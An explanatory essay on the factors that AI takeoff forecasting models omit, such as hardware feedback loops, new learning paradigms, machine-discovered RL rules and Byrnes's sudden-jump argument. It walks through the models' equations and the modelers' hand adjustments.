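# Omitted factors that could make AI takeoff faster than quantitative models project

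## How takeoff models turn compute and research into a forecast

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of cognitive work to far exceeding humans at nearly all of it. Its length determines how much time governments, companies and researchers would have to notice and respond. Earlier writers argued about that length mostly in words. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), expected an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought in 2014 that the last stretch, from human-level AI to superintelligence, could plausibly take days or weeks.

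Since 2023, a small group of researchers has modeled AI takeoff with equations that take computing power and research effort as inputs and output a forecast in years. Some factors these models omit would shorten the forecast. For example, AI might discover a better way for machines to learn, a government might spend a wartime budget on a single project, or a thief might copy a finished model. How much each would matter depends on what the equations already include.

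### Crossing the gap

Much of the later work builds on the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), a simulation that Tom Davidson published in 2023 with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Davidson measures takeoff as the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that firms would profit from automating the task and could reorganize to do so within a year if they made that a priority. The measure therefore tracks what AI could do if firms used it, and excludes delays from slow adoption.

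The unit of progress is effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Engineers count physical computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the FLOP, effective compute doubles, just as if they had bought twice the chips. Davidson's illustration is that one FLOP spent with 2025 software might be worth ten spent with the software of 2020. For the largest training run in the world at any moment, he writes:

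effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Growth rates of multiplied quantities add, so:

growth of effective compute = growth of software + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of spending

The length of takeoff also depends on the effective FLOP gap, which is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson puts the gap at 4 orders of magnitude (OOM, or factors of ten), with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The evidence for this is thin, as he acknowledges. GPT-3 took about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 5 OOM. If one extrapolates "heroically" from the link between brain size and test scores in humans, a brain ten times larger would add about 120 IQ points, which suggests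 a smaller gap, nearer 2 OOM.

A first estimate of takeoff time is the distance divided by the speed. Davidson expects companies to triple the share of the world's AI chips used in a single training run each year, once investors and governments recognize AI's value, until the share reaches a ceiling. He estimates that this covers 1 OOM of the gap. The remaining 3 OOM have to come from more chips in the world, better chips and better software. In his model, global spending on chips doubles about every three years, FLOP per dollar doubles every three years at first and faster later, and software doubles every 2.2 years. Together these add about 0.4 OOM a year, so covering 3 OOM takes roughly 8 years. The rising share of chips adds no time because it rises during the same years.

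The arithmetic is crude, but it shows that the length of takeoff depends heavily on the size of the gap. With a gap of 2 OOM, the rising share of chips closes half of it, and takeoff shrinks to two or three years. At 0.4 OOM a year, any one-time gain of one OOM of effective compute shortens takeoff by roughly two and a half years.

The speeds are now out of date. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, puts the recent growth of effective training compute at about tenfold, or one OOM, a year. If that growth continued, a 4 OOM gap would close in four years even without help from automation.

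### What automation adds

Unlike the toy calculation, the FTM accounts for companies using the AI they build. Each step of the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and, from that, the share of tasks AI can now do. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, a training run equivalent to 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms produces AI that can do 20% of tasks, and one equivalent to 10^36 FLOP produces AI that can do all of them. AI then takes over the share of tasks it can do in software research, hardware research and the wider economy. This speeds up all three, so the next training run is larger than it would otherwise have been.

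If AI can do half the tasks in a research field, people can move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice the labor and output doubles. AI also does far more of its own half than people ever did, which raises output further until the human tasks become the limit. Davidson estimates that automating a share *f* of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1−*f*) and 1/(1−*f*)³. The exponent comes from his guess at how well more work on one task can make up for less on another. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to about 2, automating half by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters by 4 to 64. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late in the transition to full automation.

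Davidson uses semi-endogenous growth models, in which research produces progress but each further gain needs more effort than the last. From historical data, he estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research has brought about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, though he calls this estimate shaky. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has brought about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. He also limits how much thinking alone can achieve, because some tasks need machines and software research needs chips for experiments. Even with unlimited AI workers, a shortage of equipment would eventually limit progress.

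A fuller simulation of human investment, which includes delays and bottlenecks that the toy calculation ignores, lengthens the takeoff estimate to about 12 years without automation. Automation makes takeoff about two and a half times as fast, which brings the best guess down to about 5 years.

The figure people usually quote from the FTM is lower still, a median of about 3 years. It comes from a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model many times with parameter values drawn at random from the ranges Davidson thinks plausible. In some draws, AI that can do every task needs little compute. The gap must then be small, because it cannot exceed the distance from today's systems to that AI. Excluding wide gaps from those draws lowers the median gap to about 3.3 OOM and the median takeoff to about 4 years. AI research may also be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, in which case AI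 is already speeding up its own development when takeoff begins. This possibility shortens the median by about another year. Takeoff takes 0.8 years or less in a tenth of the runs and 12.5 years or more in another tenth.

### Coders, experiments and research taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates a single leading AI company. It measures takeoff from the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace the company's whole coding staff, to artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The FTM measures a different period, so the two models' takeoff durations are not directly comparable. The *AI Futures Model* forecasts when the AC will arrive by extrapolating the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete.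 After the AC, the model's forecast depends on how fast the company does research.

They have three steps. In the first, coding labor and experiment compute combine into experiment throughput, the rate at which the company gets experiments done:

*X* = [*α*·(*C*^*ζ*)^*ρ* + (1−*α*)·(*L*^*λ*)^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *L* is coding labor, human and AI together, *C* is the compute set aside for experiments, and *α* sets the weight of compute against labor. The discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a second posting of the same text, gives default values of about 0.5 for *λ*, 0.65 for *ζ* and −0.155 for *ρ*. The exponent *λ* is the parallelization penalty, the loss from having more workers work at the same time. At 0.5, a hundred times as many coders count as only ten times as many. The negative *ρ* makes labor and compute complements, so adding one without the other speeds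 up research only to a limit. That limit is uncertain, and the modelers' 90% interval for how much faster research would go with unlimited coders runs from 2 to 201 times.

In the second step throughput meets judgment:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. The modelers set the median human researcher at 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7, meaning the latter gets 3.7 times as much from the same experiments. AI taste rises with effective compute. At first it replaces only the taste of the weakest human researchers, so the company's average taste barely rises. Once AI taste exceeds that of the best researchers, everyone's experiments follow the AI's choices, and the average rises with every improvement in the AI.

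The third step turns effort into better software, where *S* is software efficiency:

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1−*β*) × research effort

The parameter *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *S* shows that the growth rate of software equals research effort divided by *S*^*β*. If effort stays fixed while software improves, growth slows. To keep growth steady through one doubling of *S*, the company needs 2^*β* times the effort. Effective compute is software multiplied by the company's training compute, so better software increases it. More effective compute brings better coders and better taste, which speed up software research again.

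The growth law goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995, and other forecasters use it with different inputs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses experiment compute as its only input, assuming that chips rather than people limit research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) keeps the law but reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to 8. Thomas Kwa, who built the simpler model, left out research taste, so he treats his results as a forecast of when automation arrives, not how fast takeoff goes afterwards. He notes that takeoff could be faster than his model predicts if superhuman taste makes AI research many times more efficient.

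Taste matters so much because it is the only input that experiment compute does not limit. If coding and compute stay fixed while each doubling of effective compute brings *m* doublings of taste, research effort grows in proportion to *S*^*m*, and the growth rate of software is proportional to *S*^(*m*−*β*). When *m* is larger than *β*, each doubling of software takes less time than the one before, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. When *m* is smaller, growth slows because better taste does not fully offset ideas becoming harder to find.

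With the median parameters, each doubling of the speed-up from AI research takes about 20% longer than the last, according to a note in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The note gives the ratio as 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), which fits a *β* of 0.315 and an *m* of 0.248. But the doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% each one takes less than 0.7 times as long as the one before. Progress continues even in the slower simulations because the company keeps buying chips. With the parameter values of Eli Lifland, one of the modelers, the model gives a 26% chance of going from AC to ASI in under a year and a 43% chance in under three, before the adjustments he makes by hand.

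### When software improvement feeds on itself

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, with no increase in hardware. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the condition for this with an imaginary lab that has a fixed stock of chips. The lab starts with one AI that writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the AI's efficiency. The same chips can then run two AIs, and after another doubling, four. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more papers than the last, and whether progress accelerates depends on how many more.

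| Doubling of efficiency | AIs at work | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The workforce doubles each time in both cases. If the number of papers triples each time, the work grows faster than the workforce and progress slows. If it rises by half, the workforce grows faster than the work, and each step takes so much less time than the last that the calculated progress becomes infinite after eight months. Real software would reach physical limits long before that.

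Eth and Davidson use one number, *r*, to describe whether progress speeds up or slows down. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. At *r* = 1, each doubling needs twice the work of the last, the doubled workforce just keeps up, and growth stays exponential. Above 1, progress accelerates, and below 1, it slows. The tripling case in the table corresponds to an *r* of about 0.6 and the other to about 1.7. They also work through a more realistic case, in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With an *r* of 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With an *r* of 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress slows, but software still becomes about 30 times better within a year.

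One can estimate *r* from the past by comparing the growth of the research workforce with the growth of algorithmic efficiency. For computer vision, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found a median of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the number of researchers is a poor measure of research, and that training efficiency in image recognition differs from the kind of progress the feedback loop depends on.

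In their later paper Davidson and Houlden write the same idea in the growth law of the AI Futures Model, with cognitive labor and experiment compute as inputs:

d*S*/d*t* ∝ (*L*^*α* × *C*^(1−*α*))^*λ* × *S*^(1−*β*)

The model holds compute *C* constant. Since AI does all the research, labor *L* is proportional to the software level *S*. The growth rate of software is then proportional to *S*^(*λα*−*β*), so progress accelerates when *r* = *λα*/*β* is greater than 1. The median values are 0.6 for the parallelization penalty *λ*, 0.5 for labor's share *α* and 0.25 for *β*, which makes *r* equal to 1.2. At that value progress accelerates only slightly, with each doubling of software taking about 97% as long as the one before.

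Davidson and Houlden reached their value of 1.2 for *r* by adjusting Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They first raised it to about 4, because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper and because training after the initial run adds further gains. They then lowered it because experiment compute and the scale of hardware would stay fixed and the easy discoveries would run out. These adjustments are large and several are judgment calls, so the result could easily have been below 1, as their range of 0.4 to 3.6 reflects. They put the chance that progress accelerates at first at about 60%. They also assume a limit on software somewhere between 6 and 16 OOM above the first fully automated researchers, so *r* falls as software improves and every explosion eventually slows. Their model gives a roughly 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates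 happens in one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth does.

In the same notation, the median of the AI Futures Model has an *r* of about 0.8, with *m* substituted for *λα*. The comparison is loose because *m* covers only taste, while *λα* covers all cognitive labor. Still, two careful models by people who read each other's work fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and a modest change in any exponent would move either model across it.

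The parallelization penalty reduces the benefit of adding workers but not of making them think faster. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. With their median parameters, the extra numbers speed up software progress about 2.8 times and the extra speed about 5.5 times, for a combined factor of 15. The penalty also has the same strength at every scale, so doubling a workforce of a billion helps by the same proportion as doubling a workforce of a hundred. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes this and argues that forecasts also need to account for how fast technology improves our ability to use growing amounts of research effort at once. If that ability lags, this omission makes the standard models' forecasts too fast rather than too slow.

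### Absent, capped or smoothed

An accelerating factor can be missing from equations like these in three ways, and the way decides what a correction should look like.

A takeoff model may have no term at all for a factor. In the FTM, developers reach AI that can do every task by improving and scaling up approaches within the existing paradigm of training large neural networks. Software improves along a curve, and the model has no variable for a new approach that would start a different one. The AI Futures Model follows one leading project, so it cannot represent the effects of a rival obtaining that project's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. To include a missing factor, a modeler has to add a term and estimate how likely the event is and how large it would be.

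A model can also include a factor but cap it at a limit the modeler chose. The FTM caps the share of the world's chips in one training run, and Davidson and Houlden's paper caps software. In the AI Futures Model, no doubling can take less than half as long as the one before. Correcting a cap means changing one number, and this often doesn't affect the forecast. For instance, Davidson caps spending on a training run at about 1% of world GDP, but in his simulations AI usually masters every task before any run gets that expensive. A cap matters only in the simulations that reach it, which tend to be the fast ones.

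A factor is hardest to judge when modelers have smoothed it into a trend. Software has improved through new architectures, better data, heavier use of chips and longer reasoning at inference, and a fitted growth rate averages over all of them. The trend already includes past breakthroughs, so a modeler who adds the next ordinary breakthrough on top counts it twice. But the average hides the timing and size of individual advances. Ten small advances over five years and one large advance in a single month can leave *S* at the same level, yet the large one gives everyone outside the laboratory only a month to react. If an advance is bigger than any in the fitted data, the model omits the part that exceeds past advances.

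## What the modelers say their models leave out

Takeoff modelers rarely adopt a simulation's output as their own forecast. They list what their equations leave out, and some then adjust the probabilities by hand to compensate. Davidson widened his forecast in both directions, and the AI Futures Project forecasters shifted theirs toward a faster takeoff. Davidson and Houlden left theirs unchanged but warned that it understates the extremes.

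### Jumps and delays

In the FTM, capability rises smoothly with compute and research effort. Davidson lists this as a limitation in his report for Open Philanthropy, because AI could cross even a wide effective FLOP gap quickly if progress came in jumps. He finds the specific arguments for a jump unconvincing but still gives a large one about a 6% chance. Most of the other omissions he lists are delays. In the model, developers put each AI to work as soon as they have built it, and people whose tasks AI takes over move immediately to the tasks that remain. The model also leaves out data and training environments (the settings in which an AI practices tasks), which Davidson thinks could lengthen takeoff if they are slow to build up or shorten it if they are quick.

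He adjusted the simulation's results using his own judgment to produce his forecast. He added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff lasting less than one year, mostly to account for a possible jump. He also made takeoff about 30% longer in general, to account for delays and the tedious parts of developing AI, such as gathering data.

| Percentile | Takeoff in the simulation (years) | Takeoff in Davidson's own view (years) |
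|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

The two changes cancel at the median, but correcting for the omissions raises the chance of a takeoff in under one year from the roughly 15% implied by the simulation to about 25%.

Delays in using AI can also shorten takeoff if it is measured from when AI actually adds $10 trillion a year to the world economy to when AI is capable of killing humanity. Slow adoption delays the first event but not the second. Davidson expects this interval to be many years shorter than the FTM predicts, and possibly negative, in which case AI would be capable of killing humanity before it added $10 trillion a year. A government that waited for that economic evidence would then have no takeoff period in which to respond.

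### Chips that AI designs and builds

Nearly all of Eli Lifland's corrections to the model in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post make the projected takeoff faster. The model gives a 26% chance of going from AC to ASI within one year and a 43% chance within three years, which he raised to 30% and 60%. His first reason is that the model leaves out the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. His second is that companies with vast amounts of AI labor could shift to research that needs less compute. A supplement lists the smaller adjustments he considered.

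In the AI Futures Model, the company's compute grows along a path that the modelers set in advance. That path doesn't change if an AI designs a better chip or runs a chip factory more efficiently.

In the FTM, AI's work on hardware greatly speeds up the growth of compute. In Open Philanthropy's published median results, the doubling time of FLOP per dollar falls from 3.1 years ten years before full automation to 1.2 years two years before and 0.3 years one year before. The doubling time for software falls by a similar amount, from 2.9 years to 0.2. Automation affects chip production less directly, by making the economy grow faster, which increases spending on chips. Automated hardware research is missing from the AI Futures Model and from Davidson and Houlden's paper, which holds compute fixed, but adding it to the FTM would count it twice.

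The size of the omission depends on how quickly AI's work on hardware could feed back into AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separates three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, AI improves chips by doing the research and design now done by chip designers such as Nvidia, manufacturers such as TSMC, and makers of chip-printing machines such as ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, which increases the number of chips.

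| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone accelerates progress | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about three months) | about 50% | about 12 OOM |
| Chip technology | Fitting new technology into factories and printing the chips (many months) | about 65% | about 6 OOM |
| Chip production | Building new factories (years) | about 80% | about 5 OOM |

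The modelers expect AI to automate AI research first, then chip research, then chip production. AI research comes first because AI companies can watch their own researchers work and generate the training data themselves. Chip research comes next because much of the skill passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and checking whether an idea works takes physical experiments. Chip production comes last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

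The loops combine into three types of intelligence explosion. A software explosion needs only the first loop, an AI-technology explosion needs the first two, and a full-stack explosion needs all three. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of accelerating progress at about 50%, 75% and 90% respectively, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation and war. The room for growth rises from about 12 orders of magnitude to 18 and then 23, or 32 if machines in space captured all the sun's energy.

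The odds improve with each loop because the returns look better. Hardware research has returned about five doublings for each doubling of inputs, compared with Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 for software. The hardware figure counts equipment as well as thinking, so the two are not quite comparable, but hardware's returns would still be higher after a large discount. The case for chip production rests more on simple logic. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and if they also improve the design, output more than doubles. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, though innovation has so far more than made up for scarcity.

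The two loops missing from the AI Futures Model are more likely to accelerate than the one it contains, but they take longer to get going. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year. Davidson and colleagues base this rough estimate on Nvidia's AI chip revenue, which has doubled about every 12 months. A takeoff that lasts less than a year would end before most of the new chips arrived.

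Lifland's numbers fit this. His correction raises the chance of a takeoff in under one year by 4 percentage points and in under three years by 17, so 13 of the 17 points fall between one and three years. He expects hardware to matter most when improvements in research taste don't accelerate progress on their own, since ASI could then still arrive within three years. Leaving out hardware mainly makes slow takeoffs look too slow, and has little effect on whether the fastest ones take months or weeks.

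Davidson and Houlden's model holds compute fixed, so it would show a slowdown that does not happen in one of three scenarios that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible. In their gradual scenario, software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate progress, and a full-stack explosion starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast later. In the bumpy scenario, a software explosion slows after about 3 orders of magnitude, and the hardware loops pick up after a pause. The rapid scenario is the one without a slowdown. Software improves by 6 orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI cuts the delays in chip design and factory building so much that hardware takes over before software slows.

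The type of explosion also affects who leads it. A software explosion needs only existing chips and algorithms, most of which the US controls, whereas a full-stack explosion needs mines, power plants and factories, which would give a larger role to countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

### How much rests on measurement

The modelers admit that very little of this is based on measurement. The firmest number is the historical return on hardware research, which supports the direction of Lifland's correction, but nobody has derived the size of that correction from data.

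Davidson's own estimates show how imprecise such probabilities are. In 2023 he gave about a 65% chance that AI would go through at least a temporary software explosion on roughly fixed hardware. In March 2025 he and his colleagues put the chance that the software loop accelerates at about 50%. The definitions differ slightly, but the 15-point gap between these estimates is much larger than Lifland's 4-point adjustment to the chance of a one-year takeoff.

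A deeper problem with the AI Futures Model is that its result depends heavily on how quickly AI's research taste improves as AI becomes more capable in general. The modelers expect research taste to be the cause if takeoff is fast. In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that this rate of improvement had essentially not been studied, at least in public. The modelers estimated it from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on other measures. Lifland's median for the time from AC to ASI is two years, and his 80th percentile is ten years or a little more. An experiment that tested how well successive AI models predict the results of research would probably narrow that range more than further adjustment by hand.

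Rebuilding the model also changed the forecast more than any adjustment did. The AI Futures Project published an earlier takeoff model in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. In that model's median case, each doubling of the speed-up from AI research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the December model it takes about 1.2 times as long, so the doublings went from speeding up to slowing down. Most of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how fast research taste improves.

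Adjusting a model's estimate by hand has worked at least once. The project's earlier timelines model gave December 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, a milestone somewhat beyond the AC. Lifland distrusted that estimate and said 2030, which he now thinks was closer. For the same reason, he moved his median for the AC from the new model's estimate of late 2030 to mid-2032. He suspects that unknown errors also make the model's takeoff too fast, but he gives more weight to the missing hardware and the shift in research. Someone who gave more weight to the unknown errors could conclude from the same model that takeoff will be slower than it predicts.

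*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved probability from the slow end of the model's range to the fast end, as Lifland did, and said he had "just eyeballed" the resulting distribution. He trusts the model less on takeoff than on when takeoff will start. He also doubts its tendency to pair an early start with a fast takeoff, because a later start would leave more unused compute to draw on. He thinks disagreements about how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than evidence about any parameter, and he expected little such evidence within a year.

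The first update of 2026 supports his claim. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both were responding to METR's revised time horizon measurements and to new models that had continued the fast trend. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier. Because both milestones moved by about the same amount, they expected takeoff to start sooner but barely changed their estimates of its length.

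### Progress that does not follow the trend

In their summary for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden explain that their paper extrapolates smooth trends and so leaves out two possibilities. Superhuman AI might find a radically new kind of progress, or the current approach might stop yielding improvements soon after AI takes over the research. They conclude that they underestimate the chance of both very large and very small explosions, but they do not estimate by how much or adjust their results to compensate.

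The modelers also leave out growth in compute, but its effect is easier to estimate. They assume that compute has accounted for half of recent AI progress, so if it kept growing at its recent rate, it would add about half a year's worth of progress each year, not counting the extra experiments it would allow. That is modest compared with the three or more years of progress that they think software alone will probably produce in one year.

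A new paradigm could add far more. Thirty years of progress in one year would take either about 30 orders of magnitude of further software efficiency or a major paradigm shift. Davidson and Houlden put the limit on further efficiency gains at 16 orders of magnitude at most, and consider a paradigm shift the likelier route. Their model therefore leaves out the fastest outcomes. In the AI Futures Project's post, Kokotajlo expects paradigm shifts to begin soon after AI dramatically speeds up research. He says they might enable AI to learn continually on the job and to learn from far less data, but he gives no probability for either.

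## Learning methods discovered by AI

Kokotajlo expects paradigm shifts soon after AI speeds up research, which assumes that AI can find new ways for machines to learn. AI has already done this in a narrow sense in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards and adjusts its behavior to collect more of them. An update rule turns the agent's experience into changes to its neural network. Human researchers usually write these rules as equations, after much trial and error. Many rules use temporal-difference learning, which trains the agent to predict the value of an action, meaning the reward it can expect to collect afterwards, and corrects each prediction using the next one.

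*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) treated it as an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to fundamental concepts in reinforcement learning. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team with several of the same members published a partial answer in *Nature*.

### A learning rule found by machine

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025) uses a second neural network, the meta-network, in place of the hand-written equations for updating an agent. The agent's own network chooses actions and also makes extra predictions that have no assigned meaning. The meta-network uses these outputs and the agent's rewards to define the loss, the measure of error that the agent's training reduces. The meta-network's parameters start out random, so the first update rule is also random and teaches the agents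 nothing useful.

To improve the rule, the researchers set up a large population of agents, each in its own environment and all learning from the same meta-network. The system estimates how well the agents perform and then calculates a meta-gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the meta-network so that agents trained with it would perform better. After the adjustment, the agents continue learning under the slightly better rule and the cycle repeats, so the rule improves while the agents are improving at their games. When the search ends, the researchers can use the finished rule to train new agents.

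The meta-gradient takes a lot of computation, because the system has to work out how a change in the rule would have altered the agents' learning. The team built a framework that handles hundreds of agents at once. To save memory, it recalculates some intermediate results as needed and moves parameters off the chip. It also does part of the arithmetic at lower precision.

Oh and colleagues discovered the first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games, a standard test set. For the second, Disco103, they added ProcGen, a set of 16 games with program-generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They then tested the rules unchanged on environments not used in the search.

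| Rule | Environments in the search | New environments in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | Atari | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | Atari, ProcGen, DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) differ greatly from Atari games in what the agent sees and can do. The agents still had to learn each new game from scratch, but the learning method carried over. Oh et al. report that the discovered rules beat or matched the best existing ones on several hard benchmarks. The rules also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than those used in the search.

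The extra predictions came to identify important features of events some way ahead, without anyone specifying that they should. These features included a large reward or a change in how varied the agent's choices would be. This partly answers the question from 2020, because the search had produced something to predict other than the value of an action.

Learning rules improved with more environments, harder and more varied environments, and more total experience. This finding matters most for takeoff because a laboratory that can turn chips into better learning rules needs fewer people to invent them. But takeoff models can already represent such a gain as an increase in what a company gets from its experiment compute. The gain would not help much with the chip shortage in Davidson and Houlden's model, which assumes plentiful AI researchers and a fixed number of chips.

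People also limited what the system could find by deciding that agents would be neural networks, that they would learn by reducing a loss, and that success meant a high score in a game. The meta-network could vary only the loss, and could not propose a different kind of network or a way of learning that needs no rewards. It is also unclear how the method compares with other kinds of automated search. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang et al., 2025) reports a severe lack of comparison between approaches.

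A language model can search a larger space of learning methods because it can write code, which can express almost any of them. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models propose programs and automatic tests select among them. But people still write the tests, and a test that rewards the best score today will reject an idea that does badly at first but would do better after years of work. A new paradigm may well begin as such an idea.

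### Why a new paradigm would not fit the equations

Takeoff models measure a better method by how much training compute it saves, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* does the same. This works well when the new method gets the same results as the old one with less compute, but it can fail when the two methods improve at different rates as compute increases.

Suppose that the old method's error falls with compute *C* as *a*·*C*^(−*p*) and the new method's as *b*·*C*^(−*q*). To match what the new method achieves with compute *C*, the old one would need:

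*C*_old = (*a*/*b*)^(1/*p*) × *C*^(*q*/*p*)

The software gain is the ratio of the two amounts of compute:

*C*_old / *C* = (*a*/*b*)^(1/*p*) × *C*^(*q*/*p* − 1)

If *p* equals *q*, the last factor disappears and the gain is a fixed multiplier, which is how the takeoff models treat software. If *q* is larger than *p*, the gain grows with compute. When *q* is one and a half times *p*, each tenfold increase in compute roughly triples the gain. If the old method could not reach some ability with any amount of compute, no finite value of *S* describes the improvement.

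The model in Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving capabilities as much as it has in recent years. A new paradigm would change how much each doubling improves capabilities, as well as the number of doublings.

There is some evidence that even ordinary progress has not been a fixed multiplier. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They measured the contributions of important innovations from those years in small experiments, and together these explained less than a factor of 10. A survey of other published innovations added less than another factor of 10, leaving a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

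A later summary of the work, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the past decade's gains in pre-training (the large initial training run) to innovations whose advantage grows with compute. Small experiments would miss most of that advantage. Some of what the takeoff models count as software progress may therefore come from bigger computers, which matters for any forecast in which software improves while the chips stay the same.

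Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* compares the final training runs of two models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. DeepSeek-V3 reached strong performance with about an eleventh of the chip time, but its most helpful innovations work best at large scale.

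Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that scale dependence can support arguments that a software intelligence explosion is more likely or less likely, and treats it as only weak evidence that past progress is a bad guide to future progress. If good ideas appear only when computers get bigger, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips will run out of good ideas. But if past researchers tested most ideas on computers too small to show their value, AI researchers could retest many of them on today's chips.

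### A case for a sudden jump

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, predicted a much larger break from current methods in 2025. He expects that large language models will never reach superintelligence, and that someone will eventually find a different kind of learning algorithm that does, with surprisingly little compute and effort. He thinks this will probably take 5 to 25 years.

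His main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes regards it as a single learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. The genome can encode only a fairly compact design, since its roughly 25,000 genes also have to specify the rest of the body. Yet people with essentially the same brains as prehistoric hunters invented farming, science and rockets. So there is at least one powerful learning algorithm that nobody has yet reproduced.

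The takeoff would be sudden because of how such an algorithm would learn. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, in Byrnes's view, gives them no clear way to go far beyond what humans know. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. For a long time it would look worse than a language model at nearly everything, and few people would pay attention. By the time it could do intellectual work that language models cannot, its developers would already have solved most of the hard problems.

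Byrnes therefore expects that once the new approach is clearly relevant, reaching superintelligence will take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. The forecast behind *AI 2027* estimates that the same step will take millions of person-years of research. Byrnes expects the step to take at most two years, and thinks a single training run could be enough.

Byrnes also expects training to take a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. Using GPT-4's training compute of about 2×10^25 FLOP as the baseline, that is about 2×10^22 FLOP, which he thinks is within reach of something like one gaming graphics card. Davidson and Houlden assume 10^28 FLOP for the first AI that can fully automate AI research, and about 10^24 for everything a person learns in a lifetime. Byrnes's figure is about 500,000 times smaller than the first and 50 times smaller than the second.

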